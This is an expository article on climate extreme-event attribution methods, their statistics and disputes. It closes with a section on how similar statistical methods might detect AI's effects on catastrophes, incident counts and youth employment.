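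ClimaMeter, a project at the Institut Pierre Simon Laplace in France, uses analogues for rapid studies, following a procedure described in *2026/09/21 Typhoon Dujuan* (Faranda, Tang and Zanchi, 2026). It first removes trends and seasonal cycles from the data, then finds the past days whose weather maps most closely resemble the event. These days must be at least seven days apart, so that one long storm is not counted several times. ClimaMeter divides them into a past group (1950–1987) and a present group (1988–2025), compares the two groups' weather, and uses 1,000 resamplings to test whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. For Dujuan, rain over the Tokyo region was 5% to 15% heavier in the present group, while wind speeds showed no significant change.

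ClimaMeter applied the same method to the floods of 18–20 November 2026 in Florida, where the St. Johns River broke its 1953 record at Cocoa. A low-pressure system over the Gulf of Mexico and a strong high-pressure ridge to its north drove moist winds onto the Atlantic coast. In *2026/11/18-20 Florida Floods*, Faranda and Tabuke (2026) found that such situations now bring up to 4% more rain to north-eastern Florida than in 1950–1987, with temperatures up to 1.5 °C higher. They attribute the increase mainly to human influence and estimate that it accounts for 1.5% of the rain damage.

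The 4% is the upper end of the change across the area, and it compares two groups of similar days whose midpoints are 38 years apart. The earlier group already includes some human-caused warming, so the full human effect could be larger. The weather pattern was also rare, so even the closest matches may differ from it in ways that affect rain. Winds offshore were up to 9% stronger in the present group, which suggests that matching the maps held the circulation only roughly constant. The analysis also has a resolution of only about 50 km. It shows 30 to 40 mm of rain a day for the part of the state where a gauge near Fort Lauderdale reportedly collected 430 mm in 24 hours.

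A 4% increase in rain also doesn't mean that such floods have become 4% more likely. If rain in these situations had a power-law tail with an exponent of 5, making every event 4% larger would make rain exceed a high threshold about 22% more often. But if the situations had also become 20% rarer, the two effects would almost cancel, and the full probability ratio would be 0.97.

Analogues constrain the weather less tightly than re-forecasts do, because many states of the atmosphere can produce similar maps. Buschow and colleagues add that observing a situation differs from imposing it on a model. The two approaches can give different answers if warming affects the situation, or if the situation and the extreme share another cause.

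### Missed changes and false alarms

Trenberth and colleagues criticized the usual approach for testing each event against the hypothesis of no human effect, even though the planet was already known to have warmed. For events that depend on circulation, the noise is so large that this test will often miss a real effect. They cited a 2014 collection of 22 attribution studies, over two-thirds of which focused on circulation and generally found little or no human influence. None of the eight studies of heavy rain or snow traced where the moisture had come from.

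One of those studies examined the September 2013 floods around Boulder, Colorado, and concluded that climate change had probably made such rain less likely. Trenberth and colleagues replied that the study's model was too coarse to simulate the event. The sea west of Mexico, which supplied much of the moisture, had been more than 1 °C warmer than normal, and water vapour over Denver reached its highest September values on record. They agreed that climate change had no discernible role in the unusual winds, and they did not calculate how much rain the warming had added. A later study that combined storyline and probabilistic methods estimated that greenhouse gases had increased the week's heavy rainfall by 30%.

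Otto, Van Oldenborgh and colleagues (2016), in *The attribution question*, defended the probabilistic approach. They argued that people rebuilding after a flood need to know how likely another one is, and that a conditional answer can mislead them about whether the risk has risen or fallen. They demonstrated this with the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system often used as a toy model of weather. Adding a constant push made extreme high values rarer. Yet when they removed the push shortly before an extreme that was already developing, the extreme became weaker. A storyline study of that extreme would have found that the push made it worse, even though the push reduced the overall risk.

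Otto and colleagues' main real example was the heavy rain that flooded the Elbe basin in 2013. The region had warmed by about 0.9 °C. Under vapour scaling, that warming should make rain about 6% heavier and turn a 1 in 200 year event into a 1 in 120 year event. But they reported that climate simulations still gave a return period of 200 years, with a range of 144 to 413, and that the observed trend was slightly downwards. If vapour scaling held, the decomposition implies that the weather situations producing such rain had become about 40% less common.

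Philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and historian Naomi Oreskes examined why this dispute became so heated. In *Climate Change Attribution* (2018), they argue that neither approach is right or wrong in itself, because the choice depends partly on whether overestimating or underestimating harm would be worse. In a lecture based on that work (2019), they compare the choice to drug regulation, where regulators assume that a new drug has no effect until the company shows it works, and that it is harmful until the company shows it is safe. Lloyd and Oreskes think climate scientists worry too much about false alarms and too little about failing to warn people.

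They also object that examples like the Elbe assume what they need to prove, since they rely on circulation models whose reliability is in dispute. This is a fair criticism of the simulations, but it does not apply to the Lorenz demonstration, which shows that the two answers can differ even when the equations are known exactly. It also doesn't apply to observed declines, such as the decline in winter rain in south-western Australia, where the seas have warmed. However, a short rainfall record can mislead too.

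The comparison with drugs explains how much evidence to demand before acting, but the two camps also estimate different quantities. Even an accurate conditional estimate can mislead a reader who mistakes it for the change in overall risk.

### Shepherd's common framework

Shepherd reconciles the approaches by writing the change in an extreme's probability as a sum. If the extreme requires situation C and the changes are small, then

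percentage change in P(E) ≈ percentage change in P(E given C) + percentage change in P(C).

The probabilistic approach estimates the left-hand side, and the conditional approach estimates the first term on the right. Shepherd keeps the terms apart because they have different kinds of uncertainty. Researchers can often put a credible range on the effect of heat and moisture, but may have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to changes in circulation. In that case, they can try several plausible values for the second term and show the total each would imply.

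Shepherd assumes that the second term is zero unless there are strong grounds for another value. Researchers can test this assumption when they have simulations with and without human influence, as *Attribution of human-induced dynamical and thermodynamical contributions in extreme weather events* shows for the heavy rain of January 2014 in southern Britain. The method searches both sets of simulations for weather maps like the observed ones and uses the matches to estimate how much each term contributed. The estimate of the second term is still limited by how well the model simulates atmospheric circulation.

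Taking the weather situation as given by default is clearly unsafe for some extremes. Climate models project that the Mediterranean will become drier in the cold season. Changes in atmospheric circulation explain about 85% of the average projected decline in rain, so a study that held circulation fixed would miss most of the decline.

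## Combining the evidence, and how far it can be trusted

A study of one flood or heatwave may use three sets of observations and ten climate models, each of which gives a different probability ratio, but the public usually hears only one number. World Weather Attribution has a standard procedure for producing that number, often within days or weeks of the disaster. At almost every step, researchers make choices that can change the result.

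### From the disaster to the statement

Philip and colleagues describe an eight-step procedure that starts with a trigger for deciding which disasters to study, such as a threshold for deaths or economic losses, or a request from a weather service or aid organisation. Thresholds for absolute losses would favour populous and rich countries, so Philip and colleagues also recommend considering losses as a share of the population or economy. They say researchers should not choose an event because of the result they expect, although researchers often seem to do this in the published literature. Even a neutral trigger produces a skewed collection of studies, because extremes that climate change has made rarer prompt fewer studies.

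The researchers then define the event by choosing a variable, area, duration and season, which they try to match to the harm. Afternoon temperature may be the best measure in India, where heat mainly affects people working outdoors, while a three-day average may suit Europe, where heat mainly affects elderly people indoors. The definition can strongly affect the result. Averaging heat over a larger area reduces noise and so raises the probability ratio. Choosing the area and duration for which the weather was most unusual gives a very long return period.

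Philip and colleagues prefer to define events by the weather rather than by deaths or damage, because preparedness can change faster than the climate. In Paris and Barcelona, deaths from heat more than halved after the cities introduced heat plans.

Next, the researchers fit a distribution to the observations to estimate the event's current return period and trend. They continue even if the trend is not significant, because the event's probability may have changed before the trend emerges from the noise. They then check which climate models simulate extremes realistically. For each model that passes, they calculate the probability ratio and the change in intensity over the same rise in global temperature as in the observations. In the sixth step, the synthesis, they combine these results. They then examine who was exposed and vulnerable, and publish their statement.

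### Weighting observations and models

Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution*, explain the synthesis. They work with the logarithm of the probability ratio, because its errors are closer to a bell curve. For the observations, they take a simple average of the estimates from the different datasets and give it a variance of

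σ²(obs) = σ²(nat) + σ²(rep).

The first term is the sampling uncertainty from natural variability. Averaging several datasets does not reduce it, because they all describe the same weather. The second term, the representation error, measures how much the datasets disagree.

Climate models each simulate their own weather, so their sampling errors are independent. Otto and colleagues therefore weight model j by

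w(j) = 1/(σ²(j) + σ²(dis)),

where σ(j) is the model's own sampling error and σ(dis) is an extra term for disagreement between models. If the models differ no more than their sampling errors would explain, σ(dis) is zero. Otherwise, the researchers increase it until the differences are about as large as the combined errors would predict. A larger σ(dis) makes the weights more equal, so one model with a very large ensemble can't dominate merely because its sampling error is small.

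Finally, they average the observational and model results, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the observations give a ratio of 5, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 24, and the models give a ratio of 2, with an interval from 1.01 to 4.0. The standard errors of the log ratios are 0.8 and 0.35, so the models receive 84% of the weight and the combined ratio is 2.3. With equal weights it would be 3.2.

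Otto and colleagues chose to weight by variance partly to avoid missing real changes. With equal weights, the large uncertainty in short observational records would make many results statistically insignificant, which could create a false sense of security. But weighting by variance can produce overconfident results if the models share an error, so the researchers also calculate the equally weighted average and use judgement to choose between the two.

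For heavy rain in the Seine basin, models and observations agreed well, so researchers used the weighted result. For potential evaporation in western Ethiopia, both the models and the reconstructions of past weather disagreed widely, and the researchers trusted the equally weighted result more. They did not combine the results for winds like those of Cyclone Friederike, a European storm. Observed storminess over land had fallen sharply, but the models did not reproduce this, partly because they leave out changes in the roughness of the land surface.

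Researchers used to replace a ratio's infinite upper limit with 10,000. This number was arbitrary, and it could change the combined result because an interval's width determines its weight. Otto and colleagues instead set the upper limit three times as far above the best estimate as the lower limit is below it, on the log scale. If the best estimate is 20 and the lower limit is 4, the lower limit is a factor of 5 below the best estimate, so the upper limit is a factor of 5³ above it, at 2,500.

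For a 2023 heatwave in Madagascar, the combined ratio was 4,920 (lower limit 860) with the old replacement and 3,660 (lower limit 906) with the new one. Otto and colleagues have little confidence in any of these exact values, and they report only a lower limit for heatwaves like this one, where models are known to underestimate the observed trend.

The published statement also depends on evidence outside the calculation, such as physical theory, projected future trends and other research. The statistics for the 2022 floods in Pakistan were very uncertain, but the researchers concluded that warming had made the heaviest five-day rainfall more intense, because models projected a further increase and warmer air holds more water vapour. These arguments did not apply to 60-day rainfall, so the researchers relied on earlier studies for that. Using such evidence is sensible, but it makes the final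 statement harder to reproduce.

### Combining parameters instead of ratios

Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, found that the 2024 method usually gives intervals that are too wide. If ten models are independent and equally precise, the standard error of their average should be that of one model divided by √10. The 2024 formula does not reduce it, so the interval is about 3.2 times too wide. The formula for combining models with observations then doubles the variance.

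In the example with ratios of 5 and 2, the 2024 formula gives a combined interval from 0.95 to 5.6, which includes a ratio of 1 even though each source's own interval excludes it. Removing the extra factor of two gives an interval from 1.2 to 4.3, which excludes 1. The error therefore partly defeats the purpose of the weighting, which was to avoid missing real changes.

Haufs and colleagues propose corrections to these formulas and a different method. They estimate the location, scale, shape and response to global temperature for each dataset and model, combine these parameters, and only then calculate a single probability ratio. This makes infinite ratios less common. In the hypothetical town whose hottest days became more likely, a shape of −0.1 gave a ratio of 10 and a shape of −0.3 gave an infinite one. Those two ratios can't be usefully averaged, but the average shape, −0.2, gives a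 ratio of about 200. Researchers can also use the combined parameters to calculate ratios for other thresholds or levels of warming.

The new method requires the stronger assumption that the chosen type of distribution is right for the real climate and for every dataset and model. When researchers combine ratios instead, a poor fit can count as part of the representation error, as long as it does not push all the ratios in the same direction.

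Haufs and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data resembling the rainfall of Storm Boris, which flooded parts of central Europe in September 2024. They used two observational records, of 75 and 50 years, and ten models, and set the true ratio at about 2.6. The corrected formulas and the new method both did substantially better than the 2024 method. For the real storm, both detected a significant human influence, while the 2024 method did not.

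However, the narrower intervals are valid only if the models' errors are independent and average to zero. The excess width of the 2024 intervals happens to give some protection against a bias that the models share, but that width is unrelated to the size of the bias.

### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6 °C. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues showed in *Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* (2022) that temperatures were far above the upper bounds of GEV distributions fitted to historical data, so those fits implied that the heatwave was impossible even in the current climate.

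World Weather Attribution therefore had to include the heatwave itself in the fit to get a finite return period, which was about 1,000 years. Assuming this return period, the group estimated that human influence had made such an event at least 150 times more likely and about 2 °C hotter. It also raised the possibility that an unknown process had made such heat more likely than the statistics and models suggested. In that case, the heatwave could be something like a 1-in-50-year event, as the US government site climate.gov explained in *Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully*.

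More research has not narrowed the range of estimates much. *Synthesis of Publications on the Anomalous June 2021 Heat Wave* (Fleishman, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) reviewed over 70 articles. According to a co-author's summary, the University of Washington's *A New Paper Synthesizing Studies on the June 2021 Pacific Northwest* (2025), studies based on observations estimated a return period of 200 to 1,000 years and a probability ratio of 340 or more, including infinity. Studies based on climate models estimated return periods from 56 to 100,000 years and ratios of at least 8.

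Much of this spread is expected for such a rare event. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and a heatwave is three standard deviations above the mean, which gives a return period of about 740 years. A model would estimate about 160 years if its standard deviation were 20% too large, and about 11,000 years if it were 20% too small. The observational estimates depend on how the fit treats the heatwave and on an uncertain shape parameter. Studies also used different regions and durations.

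Estimates of intensity vary much less. *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution* (Thompson, Ermis and Athanase, 2026) compared several studies of nearly the same region. The table adds the change per degree of global warming because the studies did not all remove the same amount of warming.

| Method | Global warming removed | Change in peak temperature | Change per degree | Probability ratio |
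|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Weather Attribution's probabilistic study | 1.2 °C | 2 °C | 1.7 °C | at least 150 |
| Weather forecasts rerun in a cooler climate | 1.25 °C | 1.3 °C | 1.0 °C | 8 |
| Regional simulations in a cooler climate | 0.8 °C | 0.8 to 1 °C | 1.0 to 1.25 °C | not estimated |

The forecasts and regional simulations roughly agree once the amount of warming is taken into account. Thompson and colleagues suggest that both methods may underestimate the human contribution, because they change only some parts of the climate system and do not leave enough time for the models to adjust fully. But the probabilistic estimate may be too high, since including a record heatwave at the end of a series tends to steepen the fitted trend.

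A better statistical model can remove some of the difficulty. *Explaining the unexplainable*, a 2023 study, used several covariates and accounted for how individual heatwaves spread over neighbouring places. According to Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*, this approach could anticipate 96% of the temperatures recorded during the event. That is encouraging, but the researchers designed the model for this region after the heatwave, so the test was easier than a real prediction.

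There is strong evidence that warming made the heatwave hotter and much more likely, but not enough to choose a single probability ratio between 8 and infinity. This uncertainty could matter in court, because one lawsuit seeks damages from oil companies over a death in the heatwave.

### Confidence by type of event

In July 2026 the US National Academies published their second assessment of the field. Their news release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), reports the highest confidence for extreme heat and cold and for large-scale heavy rain, and the lowest for severe convective storms, such as thunderstorms and tornadoes. Warming affects heat and atmospheric moisture directly, and global climate models represent both effects fairly well. But those models cannot simulate the small-scale processes that produce tornadoes and hail, and records of such events are too incomplete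 to compensate.

Confidence is intermediate for droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires, according to VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*. For every type of event, the National Academies committee was less confident about attributing individual events than about how climate change affects that type in general.

Sources seem to conflict on how confidently hurricanes can be attributed to climate change. *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, by four members of the committee (Smiley, Singh and colleagues), calls confidence relatively high for tropical cyclones, while *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame*, in Eos, reports low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes. Confidence probably depends on what researchers are trying to attribute. Researchers using several methods agree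 that climate change increased Hurricane Harvey's rainfall, by roughly 20% to 38%. It is much harder to determine whether climate change made a storm like Harvey more likely to form and stall over Houston. Similarly, scientists can attribute the hot, dry weather that favours wildfires with more confidence than they can attribute any particular fire.

The National Academies call for more studies that apply several methods to the same event, which can reveal an error in one of the methods. They also want researchers to agree on a common framework of best practices, which would leave them less freedom to choose the data or event definition that gives the largest effect. Groups that routinely produce rapid studies should, they say, undergo periodic peer review.

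### An El Niño attributed before its peak

A study of the current El Niño shows how quickly attribution now happens. Aditya Sengupta and colleagues ran seasonal forecasts with several North American climate models, starting in October, and Tandon (2026) reported the results on 1 December in *Climate change has made powerful El Niño ‘6.5 times more likely’*. The team forecast that the El Niño would peak at a record 3.23 °C, compared with just under 2.5 °C in 2015–16. They estimated that human-caused climate change had made an event this strong 6.5 times as likely and added 0.61 °C to its strength.

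These temperatures are from a relative index, which measures how much warmer the central Pacific is than usual after subtracting the general warming of the tropical oceans. The estimated human effect therefore comes from other changes, such as shifts in winds and ocean currents. Without the extra 0.61 °C, the forecast peak would be about 2.6 °C, still higher than the peak of the 2015–16 El Niño.

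The ratio of 6.5 applies to a forecast peak, so it could change if the El Niño turns out weaker or stronger than forecast. A more serious problem is that models and historical observations of El Niño disagree. An expert who was not involved told Tandon to take the results with "more than a pinch of salt" for this reason. The result is therefore much less certain than an attribution of extreme heat. Other studies usually treat El Niño as internal variability. If the result is right, removing El Niño's effects as noise would also remove part of the forced signal.

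### The case against rapid studies

In *Behind the Curtain*, Pielke argues that World Weather Attribution's researchers can find a trend for almost any event, even if they act in good faith, because they choose the event, the variable, the region, the datasets and the starting year. For the 2024 floods in Nepal, they used one dataset with two starting years. It showed no trend from 1950 but a significant increase from 1979. Of the two other datasets, one showed an increase and the other a decrease.

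The synthesis gives every observational dataset equal weight, so using one twice doubles its influence. The researchers disclosed the double use and acknowledged that it distorted the weighting. Pielke goes too far when he says that the trend since 1979 must lie within natural variability because the longer record has no trend. Most global warming has happened since the 1970s, and other influences could have hidden its effect over the full period. Still, a result that depends on the starting year deserves little confidence.

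Another of Pielke's examples is a study of rain in Argentina. Four large datasets showed that such rain had become less likely, but the researchers based their conclusion on five weather stations, only one of which had a significant trend. This choice is defensible because station data can be more reliable for extremes, as Philip and colleagues explain, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had committed to it before seeing the trends.

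Pielke also objects that fitting a distribution to global temperature assumes that warming caused any trend. This would be a serious flaw if the group used only observations, but before attributing a change to human influence, it repeats the analysis in climate models, where local factors such as new irrigation play no part. The observed trend still contributes to the combined ratio, so the objection partly holds where something other than warming may have caused the trend. He also claims that the group then keeps only the models that support the trend. However, the group screens models on the statistics and weather patterns of extremes, so models with conflicting trends can pass. For Cyclone Friederike, the researchers kept such models and reported the conflict.

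His objection to publishing before peer review is stronger. World Weather Attribution uses peer-reviewed methods, but reviewers of a method cannot check which datasets a later study will include. Early results are not necessarily wrong, and the group's study of the 2021 heatwave later appeared in a journal with the same ratio of 150. The periodic reviews that the National Academies recommend would help, though they would usually come after the news coverage.

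Pielke distrusts the National Academies too, because the Bezos Earth Fund supported both their report and World Weather Attribution. The report had several sponsors, including two US government science agencies, and a shared funder does not show that the findings are wrong. James Hurrell, who chaired the report's committee, said in a webinar that recognising limitations is one of the field's strengths (Inside Climate News, *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*). In the same article, the climate scientist Michael Mann argued that models probably underestimate the human influence on persistent summer extremes, which would mean that not all errors exaggerate the effect of climate change.

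In its analysis of Storm Boris, World Weather Attribution first reported that rainfall in one dataset had increased by 50%, when the correct figure was 5%. The group corrected the error, dropped another dataset and kept its overall conclusion. Pielke sees this as a sign that the observations hardly affected the result. That is plausible, since combining observations and models can give the models most of the weight.

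Other methods nevertheless support the group's estimate that warming made the rain about 7% heavier. Thompson and colleagues report 9% from a climate model nudged towards the observed winds and 7.5% from a regional model. A comparison with similar past weather maps gave increases of up to 20%. But scaling the rain by the extra water vapour that air can hold after 1.3 °C of warming gives about 9%, nearly the same as the models. Pielke quotes a reviewer who made this point about the group's early work in 2016.

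The full procedure is more useful for estimating how the probability changed, which cannot be estimated from vapour scaling alone. For Boris, the evidence on probability is weaker. World Weather Attribution estimated that such rainfall had become twice as likely, but its search for similar weather maps found no change in how often the weather situation occurred.

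## What the record of catastrophes could show about AI

Researchers could in principle treat AI as a forcing on the risk of catastrophes, much as greenhouse gases are a forcing on the climate. They would need a measure of the forcing, an estimate of the noise, and either replicates or a predicted pattern to make up for the small number of events. There is no established method for doing this. The mapping in the table and the detection times, worked examples and proposed tests that follow it are original analysis. The measurements of AI, software flaws and employment come from named sources.

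| Ingredient | In climate science | For AI and catastrophes | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing | greenhouse gases, with global temperature as a stand-in | how capable AI systems are and how widely people use them | yes for capability, but data on use are patchier |
| Noise | control simulations and long records | past wars, epidemics and accidents | partly, because large events are few and conditions kept changing |
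| Replicates | thousands of weather stations | countries, sectors and companies | yes for small harms, hardly at all for worldwide ones |
| Predicted pattern | maps from climate models | which harms should grow, where and when | partly for jobs and cyberattacks, not for catastrophes in general |

The noise is probably the hardest of these to estimate. History has no equivalent of a control simulation, because other influences on the risk never stayed constant. Antibiotics, air travel, nuclear weapons and a nearly fourfold increase in population all affected the risk of war or epidemics during the twentieth century. Estimating the noise from the whole century would count the effects of these changes as chance variation and make a new change harder to detect. Using only the past few decades would reduce this problem but leave very few large events.

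### How long a direct count would take

Suppose a class of catastrophe, such as epidemics above a fixed death toll, has happened once every 20 years on average, and AI suddenly triples the rate. Researchers would need about 52 years of data after the change to detect it with roughly 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Over that period, they should expect 2.6 events at the old rate and 7.8 at the new one. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution and researchers require at least six events before concluding that the rate has risen, the false-alarm rate is just below 5% and the chance of detecting the tripling is 79%. Exceeding 80% takes 61 years, because soon after year 52 researchers must require a seventh event to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%.

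A doubling in the rate of catastrophes would take about 180 years to detect. A tenfold increase would take only about six, so a direct count could reveal a very large change within a decade.

These figures assume that researchers know the old rate exactly. If they had to estimate it from 80 years of records, roughly the time since 1945, detecting a tripling would take about 200 years. The figures also assume that the rate changes all at once. If it rose steadily to its new level over 20 years, a test with a known old rate would need about 75 years instead of 61.

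AI changes much faster than this. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, while the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

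Even at the tripled rate, the average wait for a catastrophe would be almost seven years. By then, many newer systems would have replaced the one that caused the increase. The test also requires the new rate to stay constant for decades, which is very unlikely if the risk depends on capability. A rising rate would be easier to detect, but only because more catastrophes would happen.

A lack of catastrophes so far would be only weak evidence against an increase in their rate. The chance of no event between GPT-4's release and December 2026 is 83% at the old rate and 57% at triple that rate. Someone who gave the tripling a 50% chance beforehand would lower that to 41% if no event occurred in that period.

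### Counting smaller harms

Small harms happen often enough to avoid most of this difficulty. If a type of incident happens 100 times a year, the same test can detect a 20% increase in less than two years. AI incident databases, catalogues of exploited software flaws and fraud statistics provide such counts.

However, each of these counts depends on how people collect it. Incident databases rely heavily on news stories and volunteers' submissions, so they grow when journalists take more interest in AI. Catalogues of exploited flaws include a flaw only when there is evidence that attackers used it, and finding that evidence depends on how hard defenders look. Fraud statistics usually count complaints, and many victims never complain or don't know whether the fraudster used AI.

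Suppose 500 incidents happen every year, and the share that reaches a database rises from 20% to 30%. The count rises from 100 to 150, an increase of five standard deviations if the incidents are independent, even though the harm has not changed. A larger database would make this false signal more statistically significant. New thermometers cause the same kind of false emergence in temperature records, but unlike greenhouse gases, AI can itself affect the measurement by changing how many incidents people find.

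Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that this model could find software flaws on its own, and that partners were already using it to find and fix them. The timing, the size of the jump and the known mechanism make it very likely that AI caused much of the increase. The series counts disclosures rather than attacks, so this strong signal doesn't show whether harm has risen or fallen. Finding an old flaw makes software safer once everyone has installed the fix, but attackers may exploit it before then.

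One way to separate harm from reporting is to compare two lists, as biologists do when they estimate an animal population by capturing it twice. If one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both, then the second database caught 30% of the incidents in the first. If it caught 30% of all incidents too, the total is

200 × 150/60 = 500.

If the databases have 300 and 225 incidents the next year, with 135 in both, the estimated total is still 500. Both databases grew by half only because their coverage improved. This calculation assumes that the databases are independent. If both draw on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

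Researchers should also count total harm instead of harm labelled as involving AI. As more people use AI for ordinary writing, more fraudsters will use it too, so the number of frauds involving AI would rise even if the total stayed the same. Deaths and insured losses are harder to overlook than incidents, and counting them doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI played a part.

### From small harms to large ones

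Even perfect records of small harms would leave the risk of large ones uncertain. If 1,000 incidents follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, the standard error of the estimated exponent is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. For events a million times as large, the 95% interval for the predicted frequency extends by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. This is a fairly good estimate for such rare events, but it assumes that the same power law holds over six orders of magnitude, which records of small events cannot confirm.

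We have good reason to doubt that AI would affect harms of every size equally. Cheap tools for finding software flaws could help companies stop most everyday attacks while also helping a few skilled groups attack a power grid. Small attacks would then become rarer as the risk of a very large one rose. Climate scientists face a milder version of this problem when they use the wettest day of the year to learn about once-a-century downpours. They can rely on the physics of water vapour, which applies to both, but no comparable law connects an online scam to an epidemic.

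The total count of incidents would not help detect a change in the rate of catastrophes, because most incidents are small. If catastrophes rose from one to three every 20 years, that would add one extra event per decade to a database that might gain thousands in the same period.

### Capability as a covariate

Researchers could also let the rate of harm depend on an AI index, as climate scientists let extremes depend on global temperature. In the simplest version, the expected number of events in year t is

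exp(a + b × C(t)),

where C(t) is the best score on the index and b measures how strongly the rate responds to it. If b were 0.05, a rise of 14 points would double the rate, so it would double every year at the recent pace of progress.

The choice of index matters more for AI than for the climate, where carbon dioxide and smoothed global temperature give nearly the same results. Epoch AI found that growth in its own index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in a measure from the evaluation group METR sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR's measure is the length of software task that an AI system can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR (2026) notes that most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it needs much longer tasks to keep measuring progress.

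That task length has recently doubled about every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold a year. When Epoch AI compared four measures of capability, it used the logarithm of task length, which grows roughly linearly. Danger may not follow the logarithm. If the rate of harm were proportional to task length itself, it would also grow about sevenfold a year.

A more basic problem is that AI capability has risen almost linearly with time, which makes its effect hard to separate from any other steady trend. Across the 13 reasoning models that led Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, the correlation between score and release date is 0.99. If a regression included both the index and a linear time trend, the variance of the estimated effect of AI would be 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, times what it would be without the trend, so researchers would need roughly 50 times as much data for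 the same precision.

Analysts cannot safely leave out the trend, because other causes of harm may be rising too. More devices are connected to the internet, and international tensions may be getting worse. Global temperature is a more useful covariate than AI progress because it has paused and dipped over the past century as well as risen. The faster AI progress since 2024 could help in the same way, since a harm that accelerated at the same time would give more reason to suspect AI. But a single change in pace is weak evidence when so much else changed that year.

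Differences in AI use provide much better evidence. The best available model has the same score everywhere, but countries, industries and companies adopt AI at different times and to different degrees. Suppose fraud rises by 30% in countries where people gained access early and by 20% where they gained it late. The extra 10 percentage points estimate the effect of early access, because any cause that raises fraud equally in both groups cancels out. This method, which economists call difference in differences, assumes that fraud would have followed the same trend in both groups if access had been the same.

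That assumption can fail because places and companies choose whether to adopt AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of AI and employment, warns that comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't is difficult for this reason, and because adoption is poorly measured and can affect companies that have not adopted it. These spillovers are especially serious for catastrophes. An epidemic that begins where AI is widely available can kill people everywhere, so researchers would have to compare where catastrophes begin instead of where people die.

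Variation in access to AI helps researchers separate causes, but it doesn't give them more catastrophes to study. Suppose half the world has AI and half does not, both halves previously had the same risk of catastrophe, and the risk then triples only in the half with AI. Researchers would need 23 catastrophes to show with 80% power that more of them begin in that half. If the whole world previously had one catastrophe every 20 years, it would now have one every 10 years, so 23 would take about 230 years.

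### A fingerprint in employment

Employment is a good place to test these ideas because exposure to AI varies and researchers have data on millions of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with, using other researchers' ratings of task descriptions. The ratings were therefore independent of the employment data, as a fingerprint must be.

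From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers in the exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, so a general fall in demand for what those occupations produce is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected older workers too.

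The gap came from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to assist them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first described this pattern in August 2025. Measured the same way, the gap has since widened from 15% to 19%, so it has at least persisted in data they had not seen at the time.

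But the estimate depends heavily on which other influences the regression includes. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Other influences included | Difference in employment growth | Standard error | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −17.9 points | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 | 4.3 |
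| working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| share of graduates | −9.1 points | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| all of these | −8.0 points | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Including the share of graduates halves the estimate. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may most easily replace the written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case including education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. These two causes have almost the same fingerprint, so more data of the same kind may not separate them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which somewhat favours AI as the cause.

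They also found that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, but had roughly returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022. The gap is smaller in national surveys. They therefore present the gap as an early indicator, not an estimate of what AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) go further and argue that attributing the decline to AI is a mistake.

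Evidence from Canada suggests a smaller role for AI. In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. They note that some trends began before AI was widely available, and that the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States could explain others. TD Economics found no clear relationship between AI adoption and employment growth across Canadian sectors. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a newer Statistics Canada study, published in November 2026.

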